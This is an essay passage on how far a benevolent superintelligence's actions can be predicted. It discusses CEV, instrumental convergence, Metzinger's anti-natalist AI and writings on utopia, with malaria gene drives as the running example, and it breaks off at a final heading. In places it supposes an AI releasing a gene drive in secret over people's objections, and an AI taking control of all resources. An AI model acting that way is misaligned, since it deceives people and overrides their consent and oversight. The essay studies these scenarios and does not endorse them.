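A person could have correctly forecast an oscillating signal and still been wrong to expect an oscillator, in the ordinary sense of a circuit that makes its own signal. Having more options makes a capable agent more likely to reach its target, but also makes the target more likely to turn out to differ from what people had in mind. A benevolent AI would care about what people had in mind, which should help, but its options would still include changes to laws, institutions and technologies that today's forecasters treat as fixed.

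### Easy and hard calls

*Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, distinguishes between "easy calls", things about the future that people can predict, and "hard calls", things they can't. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of the book's examples. It is an easy call that a person won't win tomorrow's lottery, even though nobody knows which numbers they will pick or which ones will come up. It is also an easy call that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can track every molecule. According to the book, it is also fairly easy to predict that people will eventually build something that physics allows, but hard to predict when they will build it, who will do it and in what order things will happen.

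These outcomes are easy to predict for a different reason than the outcome of a chess game is. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, about 14 million combinations are equally likely and all but one lose. Almost every possible arrangement of the water molecules is lukewarm water. In both cases the forecaster doesn't need to know the details because nearly all the possibilities have the same result. In chess, most sequences of legal moves don't lead to a win for Deep Blue, so the forecaster relies on Deep Blue to find one of the few that do.

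Forecasts about a benevolent superintelligence mostly resemble the chess case. Malaria doesn't tend to disappear on its own, so someone who expects the AI to end it is relying on the AI's skill and aim. If either is worse than the forecaster assumed, the forecast is no longer an easy call. The prediction that the ice will melt doesn't depend on anyone's skill or aim. Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to argue that superintelligence would end in human extinction, because they expect its aim to be wrong. The distinction still applies to an AI assumed to be benevolent, though their conclusion doesn't.

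It is fairly easy to predict that a benevolent superintelligence with the freedom to act would not exterminate humanity, and that many fewer children would die of malaria. It is hard to predict whether the last case of malaria would occur within five years or fifty, and harder to predict whether a gene drive would be the method used to eliminate the disease.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

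In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. An AI could be brilliant and care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. But he thinks it may still be possible to predict a superintelligence's aims, and he gives three grounds for such predictions.

**Competent design** is one ground for prediction. If designers can make an AI stably pursue a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, perhaps even before the AI exists, if they know who will build it and what those builders want. The prediction is only as specific as the goal. An AI successfully given the goal of minimising malaria deaths among children under five would be easy to forecast, but it wouldn't really be benevolent, because it would sacrifice anything else to save those children. An AI successfully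 given the goal of doing what is good for people may be benevolent, but the forecast is vague. Builders can make such an AI more predictable by narrowing its goal, but this may make it less benevolent.

**Inherited human motives.** An AI made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, even after enhancements that made it superintelligent. A copy of a devoted malaria doctor would probably care about malaria, and the doctor's record of treating patients and spending money could support more specific predictions than the goal of "doing good" does. But Bostrom warns that the copying process or later enhancement could easily corrupt the motives. Even a perfect copy would face choices the doctor never had to make, such as whether to alter every mosquito in Africa, and a record of kindness at a clinic is weak evidence of how it would choose. AlphaZero's human-like chess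 concepts are also little help in predicting motives, because a machine can share people's concepts without sharing their motives.

Some means are useful for almost any goal, an idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually have reason to stay in existence, keep that goal, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. He thinks this basis for prediction becomes more useful as the agent gets smarter, since a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it. In a similar example from Arbital, people who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that the cables were for moving electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

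A benevolent AI would presumably want better data on malaria, better laboratories and more money. But its benevolence also gives it reasons to hold back. Bostrom allows that an agent's final values might lead it to avoid some technologies, and that other people's preferences about its goals could give it reason to change those goals. If people are better off when they keep control over their own affairs, a benevolent AI might accept a shutdown or turn down power that it could use well. The convergent means are therefore weaker predictions for a benevolent AI than for one that only wants to compute digits of pi.

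People can also infer very little about the help itself from these means. An AI whose goal was to cure malaria and one whose goal was to calculate pi might both begin by building computers. Bostrom cautions that although people can predict that an AI will pursue these means, they can't predict the specific actions it will take.

### Filling in "good"

"It will achieve something good" is a less exact prediction than "Deep Blue will win", because chess players had agreed on what winning means long before anyone built Deep Blue. Soares and Fallenstein point out that programmers needed an exact description of checkmate before they could design a practical chess program. Nobody has an equally exact description of "flourishing humans". Soares and Fallenstein think that even a goal as concrete as increasing the amount of diamond in the world raises an unsolved problem, because an AI might represent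 the world in terms that don't match the programmers' definition of diamond.

Two AIs, each benevolent by a reasonable definition, could end malaria in different ways. One might release a gene drive over the objections of several governments and end the disease in ten years. The other might respect the objections, rely on vaccines and nets, and take thirty years, during which many more children would die. Theories of what is good disagree about which AI did better. A forecaster who had predicted only "something good" could claim to have been right about both, because that prediction rules out so little.

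The gap also changes what people can learn from a surprise. When Deep Blue makes a strange move, its opponent has good reason to think the move is strong, because Deep Blue's goal is known to be winning. Suppose an AI thought to be benevolent cancels every shipment of bed nets to a country where malaria is common. It may have found a better way to protect the children there, it may have decided that something else matters more, or it may not be benevolent. Counting malaria deaths over the next few years would help people tell these explanations apart, but only if they had already agreed on how to weigh those deaths against everything else the AI was doing.

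## What benevolence leaves undecided

Many predictions about advanced AI infer what it will do from what it could do. Yudkowsky (2008) called this mistake the giant cheesecake fallacy. In his example, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* reproduces, someone reasons that intelligence helps with baking and that a superintelligence could therefore bake cheesecakes the size of cities. They conclude that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to bake any.

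People make the same mistake about disasters. The wiki's example is the argument that a powerful enough AI could overcome all human resistance and wipe out humanity, which omits the premise that the AI would decide to do so. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen takes him to mean that anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome commits this fallacy. That seems too broad, because someone who argues that the AI would have the motive as well as the ability hasn't committed it.

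Assuming that the AI is benevolent supplies a motive, but only partly repairs the argument. The assumption rules out plainly bad actions, such as giving everyone malaria, but is less helpful for predicting which good actions the AI would take. A superintelligence could perhaps kill off the mosquitoes that carry malaria, make people immune to the parasite, or rebuild every house so that mosquitoes can't get in. Any of these would help, and the AI wouldn't need to do them all. To predict that it will choose one, a forecaster has to know that the AI would rank that option above the others and above other uses of the same effort. That ranking has to come from an account of what is good for people.

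### Four accounts of the good, applied to malaria

In the earlier example, the AI could end malaria in ten years with a gene drive that several governments oppose, or in thirty years with vaccines and nets. Suppose many people who live among the mosquitoes also object to the gene drive. If annual deaths fall in a straight line to zero from WHO's estimate of 610,000, about 3 million people die with the gene drive and about 9 million with vaccines and nets. The timings are invented, but on these figures, respecting the objection means about 6 million more deaths.

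An AI that cared only about pleasure and suffering would probably release the gene drive. The objectors' anger would count as suffering, but it would have to be enormous to outweigh six million deaths and the grief they cause. If keeping the release secret would spare the objectors that anger, the AI would also have a reason to do so. Its main reason for openness would be that people who discovered the secret might refuse its help later.

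Secrecy looks worse if what is good for people is getting what they want. People who don't want anyone to release a gene drive don't get their wish if one is released without their knowledge. An AI that aimed to satisfy preferences would have to weigh their wish against parents' wish for their children to survive. Many defenders of this account count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. Someone who fears that a bite from an altered mosquito would alter their own genes would presumably drop the objection after learning that it wouldn't, but someone who thinks that nobody is entitled to remake a wild species might still object.

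It is hard to guess how much of the disagreement would remain if people were better informed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagines a planet where people fight politically over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions see it as a moral issue, but both want fewer accidents, so an AI that knew which side was safer could settle the matter. Some disputes about gene drives are probably similar, such as those where both sides mainly want to avoid harm but disagree about the ecological risks.

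A third account lists many different goods. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure and more than 25 other items, and calls even this incomplete. Life and health favour releasing the gene drive, while self-government, if it is on the list, counts against it. Unless the list gives these goods weights, the AI can't use it to decide between them. The list does add considerations that the pleasure account misses. For example, if achievement is good in itself, it would be somewhat better for African scientists to defeat malaria than for a machine to do it for them, though presumably not by enough to outweigh six million lives.

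Respect for people's rights and choices is a different kind of account because it limits how anyone may pursue the good. An AI that strictly followed this account wouldn't release a gene drive without consent, but it would still have to decide whose consent it needs. If every affected person had a veto, one person could block the release, since the mosquitoes would cross onto that person's land. Rights may not favour the objectors, because children arguably have a right to protection from a fatal disease, and theories of rights disagree about whether violating a right is worse than failing to protect one. The AI might try to avoid the conflict with an altered gene that dies out after a few generations, so that each country could decide for itself.

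### Robots that guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* depicts machines that act on too narrow an account of what is good for people. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes them as protecting human life and preventing pain and distress, but caring nothing for liberty or the other things that people love. Robots like these would be very good at ending malaria, but they could do it by locking everyone indoors at dusk, because the mosquitoes that carry it bite mostly at night.

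Yudkowsky explains this kind of failure with a simple model. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of many parts,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is a way the world could be. Programmers who give an AI ten moral principles supply, at best, rough copies of the first ten parts. The AI then looks for the world that scores highest on those ten. If liberty is part 11, the AI will give up all of it for a slight gain in safety, because losing liberty doesn't lower the AI's score. Yudkowsky notes that human psychology doesn't really run on a function like this, so even the full sum would only approximate what people care about.

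On most accounts of the good, Williamson's robots aren't benevolent. But those accounts include liberty and give it a good deal of weight, and people disagree about how much it should get. Many would accept a month-long curfew during a deadly epidemic, but few would accept one for life.

### An AI that concludes people would be better off not existing

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes an AI that starts from human values and reaches a conclusion almost nobody would accept. The AI fully respects people's interests, and people acknowledge it as their superior in moral reasoning. Metzinger claims only that this scenario is conceivable. He says it is not a prediction and gives it no probability. The AI reasons roughly as follows.

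1. Conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, because evolution built them to deceive themselves. Almost none of them has a life in which the good even balances the bad.
2. People think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. So reducing suffering is, implicitly, a higher value for them than increasing happiness.
3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
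4. So it is in the interest of all future conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

The AI expects people to reject this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a drive to go on existing whether or not it is good for them. Anti-natalism, the term in his title, is the view that coming into existence is bad. Its defenders generally don't want to kill anyone, but they think people should stop having children.

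Metzinger accepts that the first premise might be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might give people lives that are clearly worth living, and the AI might help with this instead. He adds that wild animals would still suffer.

The second step looks weaker. A life is good on balance if its happiness is greater than w times its suffering, where w is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The feeling that suffering is more urgent than happiness supports a w greater than 1, but many lives could still be good on balance. Nearly all lives would fail this test only if w were very large or people were badly wrong about how much they suffer. Metzinger leaves open whether the AI would give suffering absolute priority or only extra weight.

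People would also struggle to check the first premise. If they say they are glad to be alive, the AI can attribute this to existence bias. The AI might be right, but people couldn't assess the justification for its plan, like the medieval builders with the air conditioner.

The conclusion also depends on which account of the good the AI uses. Most people want to live and many want children, so an AI that satisfied people's actual preferences wouldn't try to end humanity. An AI that respected their choices might argue against having children but wouldn't impose that view on anyone. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor describes the AI as built to help people with ethical deliberation, which suggests this milder role. Metzinger writes that his AI "decides to act benevolently" but doesn't say what it then does, and he expects humanity to declare war on it.

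Even the malaria forecast becomes less certain with Metzinger's AI. It would try to end the fevers and the grief, but a child who survives malaria may live for another sixty years, and according to the first premise, those years will probably contain more bad than good. An AI that only minimised suffering, and gave no weight to the child's interest in surviving, would have no reason to prefer a cure to a painless death.

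### An AI that mostly holds back

A benevolent AI might also do very little. In the comments on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, one participant worries that an AI able to answer every question would spoil research and discovery. Scientists would know they lacked an answer only because humanity had chosen to find it the slow way. He thinks the AI would have to turn itself off to solve this problem, because its existence alone takes the value out of discovery.

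Other commenters reply that an AI that wanted to solve human problems would take this one into account. It could change a few things and disappear, stop taking requests, or deal with only the most pressing problems. It could also refuse to solve one problem until people had solved another by themselves. Several doubt that the loss would be so serious, since people would still have art, sport and each other.

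Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, far too many to justify leaving the cure to human researchers so that they can enjoy finding it. But an AI might supply a vaccine and then leave people to run their own health services, even if it could run them better. Predicting that a benevolent superintelligence would transform every part of life therefore requires assuming that this would be better for people than more limited help. If the AI withdrew after supplying the vaccine, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether it had chosen to stop or had broken down.

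### From the Sysop Scenario to a procedure

In 2001, Yudkowsky described the outcome he then expected from a benevolent superintelligence, which he called the Sysop Scenario after the system operator who runs a shared computer. A friendly AI would first develop molecular technology by the fastest available route. It would then become, or build, a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Everyone alive could choose to stay on Earth or to have their mind transferred to a computer and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System. The Sysop would step in only when someone tried to harm somebody else.

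Yudkowsky argued for a single Sysop by comparing it with the future in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where minds live in many independent communities. If a separate AI governed each community, every added AI would be another chance of getting a dangerous aggressor. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards, where the ace of spades turns up sooner or later. If each AI had an independent 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among a hundred would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Strong defences would stop an aggressor, but they would also keep out rescuers if a community tortured its own members.

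This is a reasonable argument if the assumptions hold, but Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to build the conclusion into the AI. He wrote that if someone showed that the two problems didn't exist, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would lose his reason for expecting one. The AI might find that no single entity should have so much power. He also said all these speculations might be as wrong as the best ones from a thousand or a million years ago.

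In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead start from a procedure for working out what humanity wants. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

### Fred and the two boxes

The proposal starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him, because Fred guessed wrong and would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A.

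Even in this small example, knowing what Fred wants doesn't determine how to help him. A helper could open both boxes, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, advise him to ask for B, or let him make the mistake so that he is more careful next time.

CEV applies the idea to everybody. It is defined as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The box example involves only the first condition, knowing more. To illustrate the third, being more the person one wishes to be, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred wants to murder Steve and claims to be protecting other people. Fred's real motive is hatred of Steve, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred were more like the person he wants to be, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

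Predicting what improved people would want can go wrong in several ways, for which Yudkowsky offered rough measures.

Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, his volition about bananas has spread. A village might likewise accept or reject a gene drive depending on who happened to speak first at a meeting.

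Muddle is inconsistency in a volition. Fred's volition is muddled if he wouldn't want the banana once he had it but would complain if he didn't get it. A government's volition about malaria would be muddled if it would condemn the AI for releasing a gene drive and also condemn it for letting children die without one.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. At medium distance, a person would need a lot of education and argument before the result seemed obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

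The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of many people cohere, meaning that they agree strongly and few people strongly disagree. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open.

He distinguishes two uses of this idea, which he admits he confused when he first wrote the essay. One is CEV as an "initial dynamic", the procedure that runs first. The other is CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement in which the AI carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes. For the lasting arrangement, he suggests that the AI should set a few background rules that everyone can learn, without trying to perfect each person's life. One current rule he would like to change is that people age and die.

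He doesn't want programmers to put these suggestions into the initial dynamic. They are guesses that would be hard to remove later, and people may prefer to live under some other arrangement. The initial dynamic only has to work well enough to determine what should replace it, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all. This is also why he rejects an AI that grants each individual's wishes. A collective procedure could switch to individual wishes, but individual wishes couldn't change the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

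The same reasoning led him to leave out a bill of rights, although he expected people's extrapolated wishes to add one. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted a final check by someone with an off switch, but thought that otherwise fixing the outcome in advance "makes it a farce".

### Why a procedure is hard to forecast

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this general approach indirect normativity. The builders specify a way of finding out what is good and leave the AI to carry it out. CEV is one version. Another is to tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it work out what that means. Bostrom supports the approach with a principle of epistemic deference, which holds that a superintelligence would be more likely than people to have true beliefs on most subjects, so people should defer to its judgement where they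 can.

Arbital illustrates the motive by supposing that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence. If they had given it their values, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. A procedure that took account of what they would want after learning and thinking more might have prevented this, even though none of them could have predicted its result.

Someone who could reliably name everything indirect normativity would recommend could write those recommendations into the AI and skip the procedure. So the people with the best reason to use it are those who can't predict its recommendations in detail. Like the argument from chess, this rules out complete and reliable forecasts but not partial ones.

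In Arbital's other example, two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that an experiment should settle it. Each can confidently predict the result and still want the experiment, because each might be wrong. Similarly, people who disagree about gene drives could agree on how an AI should decide the question, even if each side expects the AI to agree with it.

### Whether people's wishes would converge

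*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that there may be nothing for the procedure to find. A hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician who cares about abstract problems. The post denies that either set of values is what the person "really" wants. Learning also changes what people want. For example, someone who knows how a film ends may no longer want to watch it. If so, the extrapolation might create new values rather than discover existing ones.

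One commenter replies that the film example misreads the proposal. CEV asks the better-informed person what their earlier self should do, and someone can recommend a film without wanting to see it again. Another commenter replies that if people's values depend on circumstances, the AI's question is harder but can still have an answer for each set of circumstances.

These replies deal with the easy cases, but they don't show that different ways of educating the hunter-gatherer would lead him to give the same advice. Suppose he would recommend one life if he studied philosophy first and another if he studied biology first. The AI would then need some reason to prefer one order of study, and his present wishes may not give it one.

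Yudkowsky accepts that the procedure might find nothing that humanity wants, and says the AI should not force an answer if so. But he gives two reasons to expect some agreement. The first is that many disputes rest on factual errors, which more knowledge would remove. The second is that hatreds tend to cancel out because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He offers little evidence for this second claim, and different groups can dislike the same minority.

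The later account in Arbital requires less agreement. If people agree that they don't want to die but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and not intervene over toppings. If the extrapolation showed no agreement even on survival, the programmers should suspect that they had defined the extrapolation badly.

A worse possibility is that people converge on something terrible. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of humanity would, even after full reflection, approve of creating artificial people and enslaving them. It suggests that the AI reject the result if the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors were against it. The AI would then repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes were against that result too, the AI would shut down.

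The rules for combining wishes matter as well. One option that Arbital discusses, based on an idea of Bostrom's, is a parliament whose delegates bargain on behalf of different people or theories. If bargaining fails, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this. Suppose that 1% of delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the others' preferred future is good. For the others, failed bargaining is then worth

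0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would rather give the 1% control of almost all resources than let the talks fail. So two AIs could both follow "what humanity would want" and produce very different worlds because their programmers chose different bargaining rules.

Benevolence doesn't even settle whose wishes count. A commenter on the Arbital page lists people who would give equal weight to everyone alive, to all creatures, or to everyone who has ever lived, and others who would weight people by their present influence. The commenter thinks none of these is the obvious choice. An AI considering gene drives against malaria would have to decide how much to count the wishes of people who will never be exposed to the disease.

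### First steps and the best futures

People can still agree on what should happen first. An AI would have reason to treat a child who has malaria whether it aimed to increase pleasure, satisfy informed preferences, improve health or protect children's rights. Even an AI that mostly held back would probably treat fatal diseases. Yudkowsky guessed that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to agree on it. He thought rough predictions about a whole population might be enough for "emergency first aid", even if the AI couldn't predict what each person would want. Metzinger's AI remains an exception, but its conclusion depends on a premise about suffering that most people would reject.

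Agreement about first aid is much weaker evidence of how good the long-term future would be. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. Even a world that most people would call wonderful, with freedom, abundance and little suffering, could miss most of its potential value because of a single moral mistake, such as treating digital minds badly or making poor use of the resources beyond Earth.

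The argument is easiest to see if the value of a future is like a product of several factors. If there are ten factors and a society gets 80% of the way to the best on each, it reaches 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the best possible value. If one factor is close to zero, so is the total, no matter how well the society does on the others.

One reply is that the factors may add rather than multiply, in which case a society that scores 80% on each gets 80% of the total value. Another is that more of a good thing may matter less and less, so that a happy and free civilisation on one planet already has most of the possible value. Either reply could be right, but both depend on a view of what is good, and people disagree about that.

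A superintelligence might be good at hitting narrow targets, as Deep Blue is in chess. But theories of the good disagree about which future is best, so an AI that achieved the best future according to one theory might do badly according to another. Compromise could help when the theories favor different uses of different resources. For instance, people who want to leave wild species alone could keep some places untouched, while other people changed the places they controlled. Compromise helps less when one side considers the other's use of its share an atrocity.

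A future with 11% of the best possible value could be far better than the present. A cure matters a great deal to a parent whose child has malaria, whether or not humanity later makes good use of distant galaxies. So the narrow-target argument gives no reason to doubt that a benevolent AI would relieve disease, but it does suggest that people who agree about relieving disease might disagree about what should come afterwards.

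The two stages aren't entirely separate, because some first steps are hard to undo. Health workers can stop giving a vaccine that turns out to be a mistake, but a gene drive that has spread across a continent may be impossible to recall. An AI that released one to save children sooner would also have made the decision to alter the mosquitoes for everyone who came later.

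## Why good futures are hard to imagine and to judge

To judge a decision that binds later generations, such as releasing a gene drive, people today have to picture the world it would lead to and decide whether that world is good. They seem bad at both. Most readers dislike nearly every detailed description of an ideal society, and most people in the past would probably have disliked the present.

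### Dull, homogeneous and alien

The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien, whatever they would be like to live in. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work about four hours a day, choose where they work, and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. He thinks each sentence in a summary of the book describes an improvement for most people. But when he pictures the whole, he imagines fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. Further details, such as raising children communally and treating thank-yous as taboo, make the picture worse.

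Descriptions of utopia sound dull because they lack conflict. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and friends often bond by suffering something together or by joking at somebody's expense. The descriptions sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life has to choose a particular way of living, which appeals to only a fraction of people. If everyone has to live that way, it starts to sound totalitarian. Utopias sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they couldn't list, so an invented world always seems to lack something. Karnofsky thinks a description of today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, or even fifty years ago.

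Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* makes a dystopia out of peace, wealth and advanced technology, and Karnofsky suspects that this was easy to do. In one scene, a character called the Savage claims the right to be unhappy. When a ruler replies that this includes the right to catch typhoid and to be tortured by pain, the Savage claims those too. The speech is stirring, but hardly anyone who admires it would want typhoid to return.

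Yudkowsky took a more extreme view in a 2009 essay quoted in *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, claiming that every utopia anyone has constructed is, to some degree, a place where you wouldn't want to live. This is partly because novelists need conflict to keep a story going, but Karnofsky had the same reaction to a plain summary with no story in it.

Writers can avoid these problems by leaving out the details. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a utopia that is only a framework, in which people form whatever communities they like and leave the ones that don't suit them. The framework imposes no particular way of life, but it gives readers little to picture.

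### A survey of utopias

Karnofsky collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people, recruited online through Positly, to rate the most appealing ones. Every full description averaged below 4 on a 5-point scale. Single properties did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or more.

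The best-scoring utopia resembled Nozick's. People in it can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. Karnofsky hadn't expected it to win, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government scored very badly.

The respondents weren't a representative sample of any country or of humanity. The scores also depend on how well written each description was. The winning text states that everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships, so it is hard to tell how much of its score came from freedom. People may also react differently to living in a place than to reading a paragraph about it.

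Still, we would expect the gap between the two kinds of scores if every added detail gives somebody a reason to object. Suppose a utopia has twenty features, and each independently appeals to 95% of people. Only about 36% (0.95^20) would like all twenty. So most people could dislike a good future even if they liked nearly every part of it.

Another possible explanation is that people agree more easily about what to remove than about what to add, since the three high-scoring properties all describe the absence of something bad. Researchers could test this by asking people about single additions, such as "everyone makes art". Under either explanation, almost everyone should like a forecast that a benevolent AI would end malaria, but a forecast of daily life a century later would put many people off even if it were accurate.

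### From a world without cancer to pure pleasure

Karnofsky's follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, arranges possible utopias from conservative to radical. The most conservative is the present world without cancer. It isn't exciting, but it is hard to deny that it would be better. Readers can improve it by removing other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger or other diseases. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people regard as a dystopia.

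Between these, Karnofsky describes a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care and where people make far more ambitious art and games than they can today. One artwork, which people call a "song", puts its audience through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart. Shortly after the divorce, the person walks into a bar and hears a song that fits the moment perfectly. This world still has careers, inequality and jealousy, and some people fail at what they most want to do. A somewhat more radical version adds meditation that makes nearly everyone calmer and less envious. Karnofsky admits this version already sounds a bit more dull, homogeneous and alien.

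Karnofsky also describes a waiting room with a door to each of these four worlds. People choose a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, they might be free to return whenever they like, or they might forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. Anyone can design another world and add a door to it. He finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, though he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds alone.

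In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) likewise prefers to describe a good position from which to choose a future. He thinks people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards them anyway, plausibly because it faces little risk of destroying itself, lets many moral views flourish and makes its major decisions thoughtfully. A forecaster could say much about whether an AI had brought about a viatopia without knowing what future would follow.

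Karnofsky thinks people are entirely justified in resisting a radically different world they haven't reached gradually. Many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters in Huxley's *Brave New World* do, but this change took place over time, and those who prefer monogamy can generally still have it. Someone from 300 years ago might accept the modern world after living through every change in between.

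A superintelligence could take away that protection by compressing centuries of change into a few years. A benevolent one would have a reason to go more slowly, at least with changes that people need time to get used to. Yudkowsky wrote that his one piece of advice for humanity after superintelligence arrives would be "Take it sloooow." The advice makes less sense for eradicating malaria, because more people would die during a delay and few people need time to get used to living without the disease.

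### What people would do once machines had solved everything

Utopia might be dull to live in as well as to read about. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what purpose people would have if technology had solved all practical problems. He assumes that humanity has acquired nearly every capability that physics allows and has learned to govern itself well. He then goes through ordinary activities and asks which reasons for doing them would remain.

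Paid work loses its practical point first, because machines do it better. People could still fill their time with leisure, but much leisure has a practical point too. People exercise partly to stay healthy, and in Bostrom's world a drug could keep them healthy. They study partly to know things, and a machine might be able to put knowledge directly into their brains. Shopping makes less sense if an AI is better than people at predicting what they will like. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy and the loss of these other practical reasons deep redundancy.

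He infers that if people do something only to get a result, it becomes pointless once they have an easier way to get the same result. Any purpose that survives must therefore require people to do the thing themselves. Games meet this condition. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in for her doesn't help. Other people can also give us purposes. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take your place.

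Bostrom imagines technology that could make people feel fascinated by anything, so they wouldn't have to feel bored. He treats whether their lives would really be interesting or purposeful as a separate question. The answer depends on whether interest and purpose are good in themselves or only because of how they feel.

The reasoning seems sound given its assumptions, but those are very strong. An AI that had ended malaria would still be far from having solved every practical problem, and it might deliberately leave some problems for people. The loss may also be smaller than it sounds. Karnofsky expects some readers to object that art and games aren't as meaningful as saving lives. He replies that most people today don't save lives for a living and that, as far as he can tell, those who do aren't noticeably happier or more fulfilled.

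### Reasoning from the best moments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people can know that the future could be profoundly good without being able to describe it. He worries that detailed utopias are too small, because they tend to be tidied-up versions of the present. Bostrom has compared imagining such utopias to apes wondering whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. But describing the future only as wonderful beyond understanding leaves people nothing to care about.

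Carlsmith starts instead from the best moments people already know, such as those of intense love or beauty. These moments happen, so life can be at least that good. During them, the brain changes in some direction that people value. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and its signals travel at a few hundred metres per second at most, which is far below what physics allows. Small changes in its chemistry already greatly affect how life feels. He concludes that other minds, or improved human ones, could very probably go much further in the same direction.

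The first step is hard to dispute, but the last is speculative, because adding more of what makes an experience good may not keep making it better, just as turning up the volume improves music only up to a point. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar weakness, which is that human values might be too limited for people to care about experiences very different in depth from the ones they have now. His argument also concerns what is possible, so a forecaster would still need a reason to think a benevolent AI would aim for such experiences.

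The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't assign a value to some experiences before having them. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, doesn't know what it is like and so can't say how good tasting it would be for them. Some experiences also change what people care about. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. All their friends have done it and say that it is marvellous, but also that nobody can understand it without becoming one. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

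Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person evaluates an option by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Someone who can't put a value on being a vampire can't do this calculation for the choice to become one, and learning more about the probabilities won't help.

One reply is that people can rely on evidence from others. Someone who wants to know whether they would enjoy having children can ask parents, and a superintelligence could presumably predict each person's later verdict much more accurately than any survey. Paul objects that someone who chooses this way ignores their own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of their life. The later verdict may also be poor evidence, because someone who becomes a vampire may be glad of it only because the change altered their preferences. People in Karnofsky's waiting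 room could at least try a world and come back, although their tastes might have changed by then.

Paul's argument applies far more to forecasts of new joys than to forecasts of relief. A mother whose child has had malaria knows what it was like during the fever and after it ended. She doesn't need to imagine an unfamiliar state of mind to value a world without the disease.

### The claim that a good future must horrify us

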